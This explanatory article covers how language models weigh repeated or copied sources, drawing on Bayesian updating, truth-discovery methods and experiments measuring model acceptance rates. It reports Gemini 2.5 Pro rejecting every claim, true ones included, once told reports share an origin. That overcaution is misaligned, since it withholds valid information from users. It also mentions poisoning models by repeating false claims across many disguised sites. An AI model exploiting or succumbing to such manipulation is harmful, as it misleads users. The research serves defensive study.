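# Teaching language models to discount corroboration from sources that copy each other

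## When agreement between sources is evidence

Corroboration is agreement between sources that serves as evidence that a claim is true. Courts rely on it when two witnesses tell the same story, and newsrooms when a second source confirms a tip. Its well-known weakness is that the sources may have copied each other. If ten websites give the same birthplace for an engineer, the ten writers may each have checked a parish register, or one may have checked it and the other nine copied, and the pages can look identical in both cases. Wittgenstein, as Hauptli paraphrases him in a lecture supplement on the *Philosophical Investigations*, compared the mistake of counting copies as confirmation to buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline.

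Database researchers have studied how to resolve conflicts between sources since the late 2000s, under the names data fusion and truth discovery. Their programs infer the true values from many conflicting sources and estimate how reliable each source is. Some also estimate which sources copy others, and give the copiers' claims less weight. A source here is any publisher of claims, such as a website, a news outlet or a database, and it may issue many documents. A claim gives one value for one item, such as a person's birthplace.

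Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from web text and often look things up in it, but that text contains many copies. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a near-duplicate detector over 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. This is a lower bound because many articles had near-copies outside the sample. The question is whether engineers can adapt the database methods for choosing training text, weighing the documents a model consults while answering, and training the model itself.

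### What a report is worth, and what a copy is worth

Suppose the engineer was born in either Lyon or Geneva, and nothing yet favours either town. The probability of Lyon is 0.5, and the odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, are 1 to 1. Now a website lists Lyon as the birthplace. For websites of this kind, the accuracy, meaning the probability that a value they give is true, is 65%. The figure comes from *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), which gives every report in its test problems that reliability.

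Bayesian updating is the rule for revising the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(report, if the claim is true) / P(report, if the claim is false)

The ratio here is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. One report moves the odds from even to 1.86 to 1, which is a probability of 0.65. Two more reports, from sites that did their own research, each multiply the odds by 1.86 again, giving about 6.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.865.

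Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, because adding is easier than multiplying. Even odds are 0 on this scale. Each 65% report adds 0.62, so three add 1.86. A single source that is right 90% of the time adds 2.20, more than those three combined, and a source that is right half the time in a two-way choice adds nothing. The result also depends on the starting probability. If Lyon had begun with a probability of 0.1, three independent 65% reports would raise it only to 0.42.

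In this calculation, "independent" means conditionally independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* defines it. Once we fix whether the claim is true, the appearance of one report does not change the probability of the other. Two good sources will still often agree, because both track the truth, but the condition rules out any other link between them.

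A copy breaks the condition, and Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, shows what follows. Goldman's case is a guru with slavish followers, but it works equally well with websites. Let X be the first site's report and Y the second's. The evidence from both together is

P(X, if true) / P(X, if false) × P(Y given X, if true) / P(Y given X, if false)

If the second site reprints whatever the first one publishes, both probabilities in the right-hand fraction are 1, so the fraction equals 1. Seeing the story on both sites therefore leaves the probability of Lyon at 0.65. The fraction also equals 1 if the second site reprints only 80% or 40% of the first one's stories, as long as the rate is the same for true and false stories.

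Counting ten copies of one 65% report as ten independent reports would raise the probability from 0.65 to 0.998.

The two-town case understates the problem, because most items have many possible wrong values. Suppose there are eleven candidate towns, all equally likely at the start, and mistaken sites are spread evenly over the ten wrong ones. One report still gives 0.65, but two independent reports that agree give 0.97, because two careless sites would seldom name the same wrong town. The philosopher C. I. Lewis made the same point about unreliable witnesses in 1946, comparing a chance match between false stories to repeatedly drawing the one white marble out of a very large number. Lewis also held that each witness must have some initial credibility. Laurence BonJour denied this, but proofs by Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, show that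 Lewis was right if independence means conditional independence. This is hardly surprising on the log-odds scale, where each report from a witness with no credibility adds zero.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument, that non-independent opinions carry no extra weight, and argues that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The formula shows that the principle fails when the copier is selective. If an editor checks a little before reprinting, and lets through 60% of true stories and 40% of false ones, the right-hand fraction becomes 1.5 and the reprint raises the probability of Lyon from 0.65 to 0.74. Goldman accepts that a second opinion adds something if its author would sometimes have caught the first one's error. So a copy adds nothing only if the copier is no likelier to pass on true stories than false ones,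 which is probably the case for a site that scrapes other sites automatically but probably not for a careful editor.

Shao and colleagues count three agreeing reports from one source as three independent reports if each report errs separately, as one if they are pure copies, and as something in between if they are partly dependent.

Copying between sources does practical damage in plain voting, where the value with the most sources wins. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives a small example with five researchers and their employers. One site has all five right, another has three right, and a careless third lists everybody at the University of Washington, which is true of only two. A vote among these three gets four researchers right and ties on the fifth. Then two more sites appear, one an exact copy of the careless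 site and the other a copy with a single entry changed. The careless site's values now win for all five researchers, so three of the five results are wrong without anyone having lied.

### Similar text, derivation, separate gathering, truth

Finding documents that look alike would not fix all this. Metales and colleagues distinguish four properties, and most of the difficulty in the subject comes from the differences between them.

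Similar text is the only one of the four that a program can detect just by comparing two documents. Derivation means that one report took its content from the other, which the text may not show. An editor can rewrite a news agency's story until hardly a phrase survives, and the new version still derives from the agency's. Similarity can also arise without derivation. Berti-Equille and colleagues give the example of the booksellers Barnes & Noble and Borders, whose catalogues one would expect to match closely because both had the titles and authors right. A method that discounted sources for resembling each other would therefore penalize accurate sources too.

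Sources that don't copy each other may still not have gathered their information separately. Two newspapers may each write up the same press release without reading each other, and if the release is wrong, both are wrong. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls the shared document an evidence root, and illustrates it with three analysts who predict that a firm will default. In one version, the first has read the audited accounts, the second has payment data from the firm's banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the other, all three write different, detailed arguments based on the same credit-rating report. Bara proves that no method that uses only the reports can always tell such situations apart, because the same set of reports can come from either kind of history and call for a different conclusion in each. Telling them apart reliably requires outside information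 about the reports' origins, or assumptions about how sources behave.

Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority of independent voters, each right more often than not, becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why real groups fall short of this result. Voters share evidence, concepts and methods, so their errors are correlated even under a secret ballot, where nobody can copy. Dependence is the general term for such links, including copying.

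When three independent reports, each 65% likely to be right, agree on one of two towns, they are still wrong about one time in seven. A copy of a true report is also true, so discounting a copy only means not counting it as additional evidence. The claim's probability then returns to the 0.65 supported by the original report, and no lower.

### People make the same mistake

Experiments suggest that human judgment is a poor standard for discounting repeated information. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid people to estimate a quantity from four computer-generated signals. In one task the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, with a mean of 7.75. Half the participants saw these numbers. The others saw the first signal, 12, and its average with each of the other three: 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew how the averages were calculated and could have worked back to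 the same mean of 7.75. Their median answer was 9.1, compared with 8 in the first group, because they counted the 12 several times. The two groups differed significantly in nine of ten such tasks, and tripling the payment made no difference. The error almost disappeared when there were only two signals, and most people also avoided it when they worked with both versions of the problem, which drew their attention to the overlap.

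Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found something similar with invented news articles about Japan's economy, four optimistic and one not. For some readers, the four optimistic articles cited four different experts, and for others, all four cited the same expert. Confidence in the two groups differed by 2 points out of 100, and both groups were at least 13 points more confident than people who read one article on each side. The result held when student essays replaced the news articles, so it probably doesn't depend on readers assuming, reasonably, that four journalists would not all rely on a bad expert. It also held among people who had just said that separate sources are more believable. The exception was a report of a bear on a school campus, where readers largely recognised that four articles quoting one witness amount to one sighting.

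People can discount copies when the shared origin is easy to see and its relevance is obvious. Training a model on human ratings of how convincing a set of documents looks would be risky.

### How web text reaches a model

A language model is exposed to web text in two ways. The older one, which involves more text, is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Software feeds it passages, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numerical settings) to make the actual next word a little more probable. The software shuffles the passages into batches, so those that say the engineer was born in Lyon may appear weeks apart from those that say Geneva. Nothing in the procedure compares these passages, checks who published them, or counts how many support each city.

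Training loss is a sum over passages, so thirty copies of a sentence count thirty times. If a model learned about the engineer only from ten independent pages naming Lyon as the birthplace and thirty copies of one page naming Geneva, and fitted those sentences perfectly, it would complete "was born in" with Geneva about 75% of the time. But if each original page is right 65% of the time and copies add no evidence, the same forty pages make Lyon more than 99% probable. Real models generalise across wordings and contexts, so their outputs match these frequencies only loosely, but training still pushes them to reflect how often people state a claim.

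Documents can also reach a model through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection when a question is asked and places the documents it finds in the model's prompt, the text to which the model responds. Because these documents arrive together, often with addresses and dates, a program can group the likely copies, keep one from each group, attach weights, or add a note about shared origins. Database researchers designed their methods for a similar setting. In pretraining, developers have to apply any discount for copying earlier, by removing or down-weighting documents before the model sees them. Alternatively, they can train the model on examples that reward attention to origins and test whether it also pays attention to origins in new cases.

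Metales and colleagues cite two earlier experiments. In one, repeating false claims in further pretraining flipped a large share of a model's answers. In the other, repeating a low-credibility source in the prompt could reverse a model's usual preference for institutional sources. Neither experiment separated copies from independent reports, so the work has to begin by testing whether models count copies as confirmation at all. If they do, researchers need to estimate how accurate each source is, which sources copy, and how much weight a dependent report should keep before they can apply a discount to retrieved documents, training text, or the model's own habits. The discount also has to work when people plant one claim on many sites and disguise the copies.

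## Testing whether a language model counts copies as confirmation

A test has to check both that a copied report doesn't make the model more confident and that a separately researched one does. A model that ignored every document after the first would pass a test that used only copies, but it couldn't weigh evidence from multiple sources.

Researchers ask a model the same question many times, each time in a fresh conversation with a different set of documents, and compare the answers. A single answer is not very informative because models differ widely in how readily they accept one report.

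### Building the test

The claims should be invented, because a model may remember a real person's birthplace from training, and its answer then mixes memory with the effect of the documents. Metales and colleagues used false claims about people who do not exist, such as Ta Tasken, supposedly born in Lima. Without a report, none of the four models they tested accepted more than 1% of these claims. When they tried false claims about facts the models know, one small model, phi4, accepted 7% with no report and 24% with three copies, so memory weakens the effect of copies without removing it.

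The remaining tests change one property of the documents at a time. The tester compares one report with three, five or ten that have identical text but different outlet names, then tries three reports in different words, and three identical reports from a single outlet. The tester can also add a note that describes all the reports as reprints of one wire story (a story that a news agency distributes to many papers), or one that falsely describes the copies as independent.

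The most important part of the prompt is the note that the reports share an origin. Without it, a model that trusts three reports saying "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima" more than one has not clearly made a mistake, because three reporters who had each checked the facts could easily have written the same nine-word sentence. But if the prompt states that the three are reprints of one story, a model that still trusts them more than one report is counting copies as confirmation.

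### Four models as judges

Metales and colleagues gave these prompts to four models and asked each whether the claim was true. They ran two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, themselves and used two Google services, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four are older or weaker than today's leading models. The table shows the percentage of 80 false claims about invented people that each model accepted.

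| Documents in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Five copies, five outlets | 55 | 78 | 100 | 86 |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three copies among seven unrelated reports | 40 | 93 | 97 | 99 |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
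| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies, note: one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Ten copies, note: one source | 51 | 57 | 20 | 0 |
| Three copies, false note: independent | 75 | 84 | 95 | 69 |
| Three copies, table listing their shared origin | 42 | 88 | 49 | 1 |
| Three different wordings, note: rewrites of one story | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |

Nothing in the prompts indicated which claims were false, and the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones. The rates therefore measure how persuasive the documents were rather than how well the models detect false claims.

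Llama 3.2 and phi4 clearly count copies as confirmation. Going from one report to three copies changed Llama 3.2's answer to True on 52 of the 80 claims and phi4's on 55, and changed none away from True. The one-source note made no significant difference to either model. With the note, phi4 still accepted 82% of the claims, compared with 21% after a single report. When the researchers also allowed the answer Unsure, phi4 gave it for 68% of the claims after one report and 4% after three copies, so the effect is not caused by forcing the model to give a verdict.

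Gemini 2.5 Flash has a different problem. It accepted 93% of the claims based on one unverified report, so copies could hardly raise that rate. The note lowered its acceptance to 79% with three copies and 20% with ten, but the number of copies should not matter if they all come from one source.

Gemini 2.5 Pro erred in the opposite direction. Three copies raised its acceptance rate only from 64% to 76%, not a significant change (22 claims flipped to True and 12 flipped back). With the one-source note, it accepted nothing. A reader who took the note literally would treat three reprints as one report and accept about 64% of the claims. The model also rejected every true claim about invented people under this note, and a plain table of origins with no instruction had almost the same effect. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning and did not use it to count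 sources. That may be tolerable in a filter against lies, but the filter would also block wire copy, which makes up a great deal of true news.

The two small models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Part of phi4's drop came from answers that ran past the length limit before reaching a verdict, and excluding them raises its acceptance rate from 50% to 61%. Prompt length doesn't explain the rest, since phi4 still accepted 93% when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Prompt length may explain Llama 3.2's drop. A tester who tried only ten copies would have badly underestimated the fault in both models.

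### Repeated text or extra sources

Three copies of a report under three outlet names repeat the text and also make more outlets seem to support it. The single-outlet condition separates these effects by attributing all three copies to one outlet. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims in that condition, so it was responding to the number of outlet names. phi4 accepted 62%, between its rates for one report and for three outlets, so both repetition and the number of outlets seem to affect its answers.

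Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated repetition from majority in another way, using 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They took fictional people, buildings and organisations from an existing dataset and changed one attribute of each, such as a date of birth, to an equally plausible value. This gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. The model saw both tables and had to choose between the two values. The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each answer, first with no sources named and then with an invented source above each table:

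source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

Suppose a model gives Lyon a probability of 50% when no source is named, and 62% when a government registry backs Lyon and a social media user backs Geneva. The model's preference for the registry is the difference, 12 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes any bias the model already had toward Lyon. Many models also tend to pick whichever option comes first, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

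All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one marked as having none. They also ranked source types similarly, with government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Most readers would probably find that ranking sensible, but the experiment cannot show that it is right, because the sources were invented and have no track record.

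Schuster and colleagues then set a government source against social media users in three arrangements. When two users each posted their own copy of the same table, every model switched to the social media answer, and the preference moved by 33.9 points on average. When both users appeared together above a single table, the models kept to the government answer, and the preference moved by only 6.2 points. When one user's table appeared twice, every model again switched to the social media answer, and the preference moved by 30.0 points on average.

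So the repeated text accounted for nearly all of the movement, and the second user accounted for very little. This is worse than mistaking copies for confirmation, because the models also gave little weight to an additional named source when its agreement took up no extra space. The prompt didn't establish that the two users were independent, so a small movement might be reasonable, but in that case the 34-point movement in the other layout is not. Repeating a table with no source also overturned most models' preference for attributed information. Instructing the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training was more successful.

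The three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 behaved in opposite ways in the two studies. Three copies from one outlet never persuaded it when Metales and colleagues tested it, but one user's repeated table did when Schuster and colleagues tested it. Metales and colleagues used a compressed build of the model and recorded its written verdict on a single claim. Schuster and colleagues made the model choose between two rival values and measured the probabilities behind its answer. Neither study can show which of these differences is responsible, but a result for one model on one task clearly shouldn't be reported as a general property of the model.

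Rewording seems to make repetition more persuasive, at least for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim that came in three different wordings and 76% of those that came in identical copies. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from GroupQA (Naphade, 2026), that paraphrased repetition can be more persuasive than distinct supporting documents. A test built only from verbatim copies would miss this effect, and rewording a text is now very easy.

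### Recognising a shared origin without using it

Several experiments suggest that asking a model directly whether two documents have the same origin reveals little about how it will weigh them.

Krishna and colleagues tested this with medical papers. One clinical trial often produces several publications, such as a main report and later analyses of the same patients. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to systematic reviews, tells reviewers to link these publications and treat the trial as the unit of evidence. One test claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency, and the initial evidence was the main report of the STRIVE trial. The two possible additions were a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a separate trial, ARISE. In the recognition task, the model had to pick the addition from an independent study. In the aggregation task, a separate conversation, it received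 the initial evidence with one addition and filled in a structured judgment that included a flag for independent corroboration.

GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in all 10 attempts on each of three topics, but it also flagged the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 5 attempts on each topic. When the researchers added an exact repeat or nothing at all, the model treated the evidence as unchanged in all 45 attempts. A tester who relied on exact copies would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.5 discounts dependent evidence correctly.

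Telling GPT-5.5 to group the papers by trial, and giving it the trial identifiers, reduced this error from 4 in 5 attempts to none on each of two further topics. GPT-5.5 still credited the independent trial every time. The same instruction did not help two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, which kept making the error in every attempt.

The evidence is thin, as the authors acknowledge. Five attempts at the same prompt show only that the answer is stable, so the main result rests on three topics that the authors chose. Many outputs from the smaller models also broke the required format and received no score.

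*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) is a much larger study, although its 500 scenarios are fictional. In them, messengers pass on records made by observers, and the model must decide, for example, which cupboard a binder is in. Part of the study changes one element at a time. First, one messenger passes on one record. Then the same messenger repeats it. Next, a different messenger passes on that same record in place of the repeat. Finally, this second messenger instead passes on a separate record by another observer. The prompt states which record each message comes from. The table shows, for some of the models, how many percentage points each step moved their choices across 300 closely matched scenarios.

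| Model | Same messenger repeats the record | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.3 | 14.0 | 26.0 |

Ideally the first two columns would be zero and the last clearly positive, and GPT-5.4 comes close to this. Claude Opus 4.7 responds to a separate record, but its first two columns also add up to 27 points, so two messengers relying on the same record moved its choices about as much as a real second record did. For GPT-6 Sol, a repeat moved the choices 23 points in the wrong direction, as if repetition made a claim less credible. Still, a separate record had a larger effect than either kind of repetition in all 11 models with usable results, which is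 better than the experiments with news reports and tables would suggest.

The prompt gave the models an advantage by stating the origin of every message. Most of the stronger models could identify those origins almost perfectly when asked, but they differed in how much they used them. In another part of the study, two reports came either from separate records or from one shared record. This difference moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points, GPT-6 Sol's by 0.7 and Qwen3.8-27B's by 0.4, although all three had answered every question about origins correctly. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap between identifying and using information about reliability. Qwen3.8-27B nearly always identified which of two sources had the better track record, but swapping the track records did not change its choices at all, while the same swap completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's choices.

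The gap also appears outside questions about sources. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. When asked to check wrong solutions, with room to show their working, eleven of the models rejected at least 90% of them. When a user or a tool suggested the same wrong solutions, the twelve models adopted between 93% and 100% of those they had rejected, including Qwen3-32B, which adopted all of them after rejecting every one when asked to check.

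### Why exact repeats sometimes count for nothing

Kawada and Kellis also measured what a second message adds, using arithmetic problems and nine models. A user or a calculator suggests an answer, and the researchers compare the log-odds of that answer against the correct one before and after. Their measurements fit a simple rule:

new log-odds = w × old log-odds + push from the message

For an ideal reasoner, w is 1, so new evidence adds to the existing log-odds. In the nine models, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so each message also shrank the log-odds the model had already reached, including the effect of earlier messages. If w is 0.4, the log-odds start at 0, and two independent messages each add 2, then the log-odds are 2 after the first message and 0.4 × 2 + 2 = 2.8 after the second, whereas an ideal reasoner would reach 4.

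Two agreeing messages therefore have less than twice the effect of one, and the experiments confirmed this. The rule applies regardless of where the messages came from, so it also shrinks the combined effect of fully independent messages. Only a test that includes both copies and independent reports can distinguish this shortfall from a sensible discount on dependent evidence.

Exact repeats did not follow the rule. The models largely discounted them but did take in a second message that differed from the first. This agrees with GPT-5.5's handling of exact repeats in the medical study, and with the small effects of repetition for most models in the table above. It seems to conflict with the news experiment, where three copies took phi4 from 21% to 90%. The most likely explanation is that the copies were labeled with different sources. In the arithmetic, medical and messenger experiments,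 the repeat came from the same source as the original, whereas each news copy carried a new outlet's name. When one outlet carried all three copies, acceptance fell sharply in both small models. The repeated tables of Schuster and colleagues don't fit this explanation, since they carried the same user's name and the models still favored them. Those models had to answer immediately, without reasoning, but so did many of the models in the other experiments, so this can't fully explain the difference.

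For practical purposes the label matters a great deal, because copies on the web nearly always appear under a new name.

### What a sound test has to control

Any text added to a prompt can change the answer, whatever its content. Putting seven unrelated reports around three copies raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate from 76% to 99%. In the scenarios of Zhang and colleagues, changing the order of the paragraphs moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by about 42 points, and appending irrelevant text of a matched length cut that effect to 16 points. A tester who adds a note about shared origins and sees acceptance fall therefore needs a comparison prompt with an equally long note about something else. The tester should also vary the instructions and the order of documents and answer options. When Krishna and colleagues varied the order of the instructions, GPT-5.5 still over-credited the repeated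 trial in 16 of 20 attempts, but it handled the independent trial correctly in only 14 of 20.

A model can lean towards some answers even when the claims are invented. With no information about Ta Tasken, it may still rate Lima a likelier birthplace than a small village. Kawada and Kellis found that suggestions are more persuasive when the model already leans towards them. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, and comparable wrong answers 6% of the time. A tester can control for this by using the same claims in every condition, as Metales and colleagues did, or by measuring the leaning beforehand and subtracting it, as Schuster and colleagues did.

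The test should also use claims that a single report leaves the model undecided about. Gemini 2.5 Flash was so easily convinced that the test could hardly detect any effect of copies. It helps to offer "Unsure" as an answer and to record probabilities, which can shift before the written answer changes. The test should include true claims as well, because otherwise a model that rejects everything with a shared origin would appear to succeed.

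Truly independent reports are the hardest part of the test to supply. Three wordings under three names don't show that there were three investigations, so when Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts more claims in that condition, it might be responding sensibly to apparent independence or simply to variety. The prompt has to establish independence, as the messenger scenarios do by naming separate observers and the medical study does with separately registered trials. Even then, the comparison tests only whether a model discounts copies at all. To test whether it discounts them by the right amount, the tester needs problems whose correct probability can be calculated.

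Finally, if a test's prompt states the origin of each source's claims, the test measures whether the model uses this information, which web pages seldom provide. A model that passes still needs a person or program to work out which pages share a source.

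## Estimating source accuracy and true values together

How much a report should count depends on how often its source is right, and usually nobody knows that. Measuring a website's accuracy requires knowing the true values, but anyone who knew them wouldn't need the website. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Data Fusion*.

Data-fusion programs estimate source accuracy and true values together by starting with a guess and repeatedly correcting it. A program first assumes that every source is equally accurate and calculates how probable each value is. It then re-estimates each source's accuracy from the probabilities of the values that source gave, and uses the new accuracies to recalculate the probabilities. It repeats these steps until the estimates barely change. A source that mostly gives well-supported values gains weight, which can decide items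 on which the sources were evenly split.

### What one source's vote is worth

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), an earlier paper by the same three authors, describes the method. Each item has one true value and n possible false ones, all equally likely at the start. A source of accuracy A gives the true value with probability A. When it errs, it is equally likely to give any of the false values, so it gives each one with probability (1 − A)/n. We assume for now that no source copies another.

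Take one candidate value, v. If v is true, every source that gave v was right, with probability A each, and every other source gave its own particular wrong value, with probability (1 − A)/n each. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole set of reports. When we compare candidates, the factors they share cancel, and each source is left contributing nA/(1 − A) to the value it gave. On the logarithmic scale the contributions add:

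vote of a source = ln( nA / (1 − A) )

C(v) = the sum of the votes of all sources that gave v

P(v) = e^C(v) / (the sum of e^C over all n + 1 possible values)

A value that nobody gave has C = 0 and adds 1 to the sum in the last line. The other half of the method is an average:

new accuracy of a source = the mean of P(v) over the values it gave

With n = 10, a source of accuracy 0.8 has a vote of ln 40, or about 3.7, and one of accuracy 0.6 has a vote of ln 15, or about 2.7. A source that guesses at random is right one time in eleven, and its vote is zero.

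The choice of n affects how much a source's accuracy counts. With a single false value, the vote is the log-odds of A, which is 1.39 for a source with accuracy 0.8 and 0.41 for one with accuracy 0.6, so one 0.8 source outweighs three 0.6 sources. With ten false values, two 0.6 sources outweigh one 0.8 source. Every vote includes the same ln n term, so as n grows, differences in accuracy matter less and the method approaches plain voting. The added weight is justified only if mistaken sources scatter over the wrong values. Where there is one popular misconception, a program should use a small n or, as Dong and colleagues suggest in an extension, an uneven distribution of false values.

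### Two rounds by hand

Their example resembles the earlier one about five researchers and their employers. Site 1 has all five right.

| Researcher | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT |
| Dewitt | Microsoft | Microsoft | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington |

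If every site starts with an accuracy of 0.8 and n is 10, each vote is 3.69, which multiplies a value's weight by 40. The two votes for MIT as Stonebraker's employer give it a weight of 40 × 40 = 1,600, against 40 for Berkeley and 1 for each of the nine employers that no site named. The probability of MIT is 1,600/1,649, or 0.97, and Berkeley gets 0.02. The votes for Dewitt and Halevy split the same way, and Bernstein's employer is almost certain. For Carey, the three named employers get 0.31 each.

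Site 1's new accuracy is the mean of 0.97, 0.97, 1.00, 0.31 and 0.97, which is 0.84. The other two sites' new accuracies are 0.66 and 0.47. The second round uses these figures to compute new votes, which break Carey's tie.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in round 1 | 3.69 | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| Probability of its answer for Carey | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy after round 1 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
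| Vote in round 2 | 4.00 | 2.95 | 2.17 |
| Probability of its answer for Carey | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy after round 2 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Share of its answers that are true | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The program had no prior information about Carey or the sites. It inferred that Site 1 was the most accurate of the three because Site 1 was in the majority on every item that had one.

On real data the gain is smaller. Dong and colleagues took 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who wrote a book, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. Plain voting found the right author list for 71 of them, and weighting votes by accuracy, without allowing for copying, found it for 79. They also checked the estimated accuracies of 46 stores that listed more than ten of those books. The estimates averaged 0.62 and the measured values 0.54, with a typical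 gap of about ten points for a single store. The estimates were somewhat high, but probably good enough to tell a careful store from a sloppy one.

### TruthFinder and the latent truth model

TruthFinder, an earlier method by Yin, Han and Yu, also alternates between estimating values and estimating source accuracy, but it scores a value by the probability that at least one of the sources giving it is right, ignoring the sources that gave something else. Suppose two sources of accuracy 0.8 say Lyon and three of accuracy 0.6 say Geneva. Lyon scores 1 − 0.2², or 0.96, and Geneva scores 1 − 0.4³, or 0.94. Both towns look nearly certain, although only one can be the birthplace. With n = 10, the accuracy-vote formula gives Lyon a probability of 0.32 and Geneva 0.68.

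TruthFinder's ranking of values can still be useful, and a dampening factor shrinks its scores to allow for overconfidence and for sources that may depend on each other. But the factor is the same for all sources, whether they copy or not. TruthFinder also lets similar values support each other, so a vote for one spelling of an author's name partly counts for another. On the bookstore data, it found 83 of the 100 author lists with this feature and 71 without it, which was no better than plain voting. Without the feature, it also estimated the average accuracy of the 46 stores at 0.91, when the measured figure was 0.54.

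Neither method suits items with several true values, such as the cast of a film. Dong and colleagues treat a whole author list as one value, so a list missing one author counts as just as wrong as a list with no correct names. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the difficulty with a Harry Potter film. IMDb lists Daniel Radcliffe, Emma Watson and Rupert Grint, Netflix lists only Radcliffe, and an invented BadSource.com lists Radcliffe, Watson and, wrongly, Johnny Depp. Grint and Depp each have one vote out of three, so no voting threshold can accept Grint and reject Depp.

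The latent truth model treats each pairing of film and actor as a separate true-or-false question. If a source lists some of the cast but not Grint, the model counts the omission as evidence that Grint was not in the film. It also replaces each source's single accuracy with two numbers. Sensitivity is the probability that the source lists a true value, and specificity is the probability that it leaves out a false one. Netflix's short list suggests low sensitivity, which makes its omissions weak evidence without weakening the evidence for the actors it does list.

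The model's estimates for film directors show how much a source's sensitivity and specificity can differ. It estimated a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.90 for IMDb, and 0.50 and 0.99 for the ticket seller Fandango. A listing on Fandango therefore raises the odds that a person directed the film by a factor of about 49, compared with only 9 for a listing on IMDb. Omissions from IMDb are the stronger evidence, since they reduce the odds by a factor of ten, while omissions from Fandango only halve them.

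Zhao and colleagues checked 100 books and 100 films by hand. Their model judged 99.5% of the candidate authors correctly, compared with 88% for voting, and 89% of the candidate directors, compared with 82%. They had kept only films with conflicting records to make the second test harder. TruthFinder accepted every candidate in both sets, which is unsurprising for a method designed to pick one answer. Voting did much better here than in the other bookstore experiment, where it got 71 out of 100, largely because this test counted each author separately. A store that listed only the first author therefore still cast a correct vote for that author.

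*Discovering Multiple Truths with a Hybrid Model* describes a later, intermediate model, Hybrid, which jointly estimates how many true values an item has and which they are, so a conflict between two values still counts against one of them. The single-value formula is enough for birthplaces and dates, but a program that reads web text will encounter many claims, such as those about authors, founders or side effects, where several answers are true.

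### Starting values, topics and sources with few claims

Why should agreement reveal accuracy at all? Joglekar, Rekatsinas and colleagues (2015), in *SLiMFast*, use a simple relation for questions with two possible answers. Two independent sources of accuracy A agree when both are right or both are wrong, and

P(agree) − P(disagree) = (2A − 1)²

Sources that are right 80% of the time agree on 68% of questions and disagree on 32%. The difference is 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and A comes out at 0.8. But −0.6 is a square root of 0.36 too, and it gives an accuracy of 0.2. A world in which every source is usually wrong and every answer is reversed would produce exactly the same agreements, so the program has to assume from the start that sources are more often right than wrong. (The relation also shows what copying does. A site and its exact copy agree on everything, so their apparent accuracy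 is 1.)

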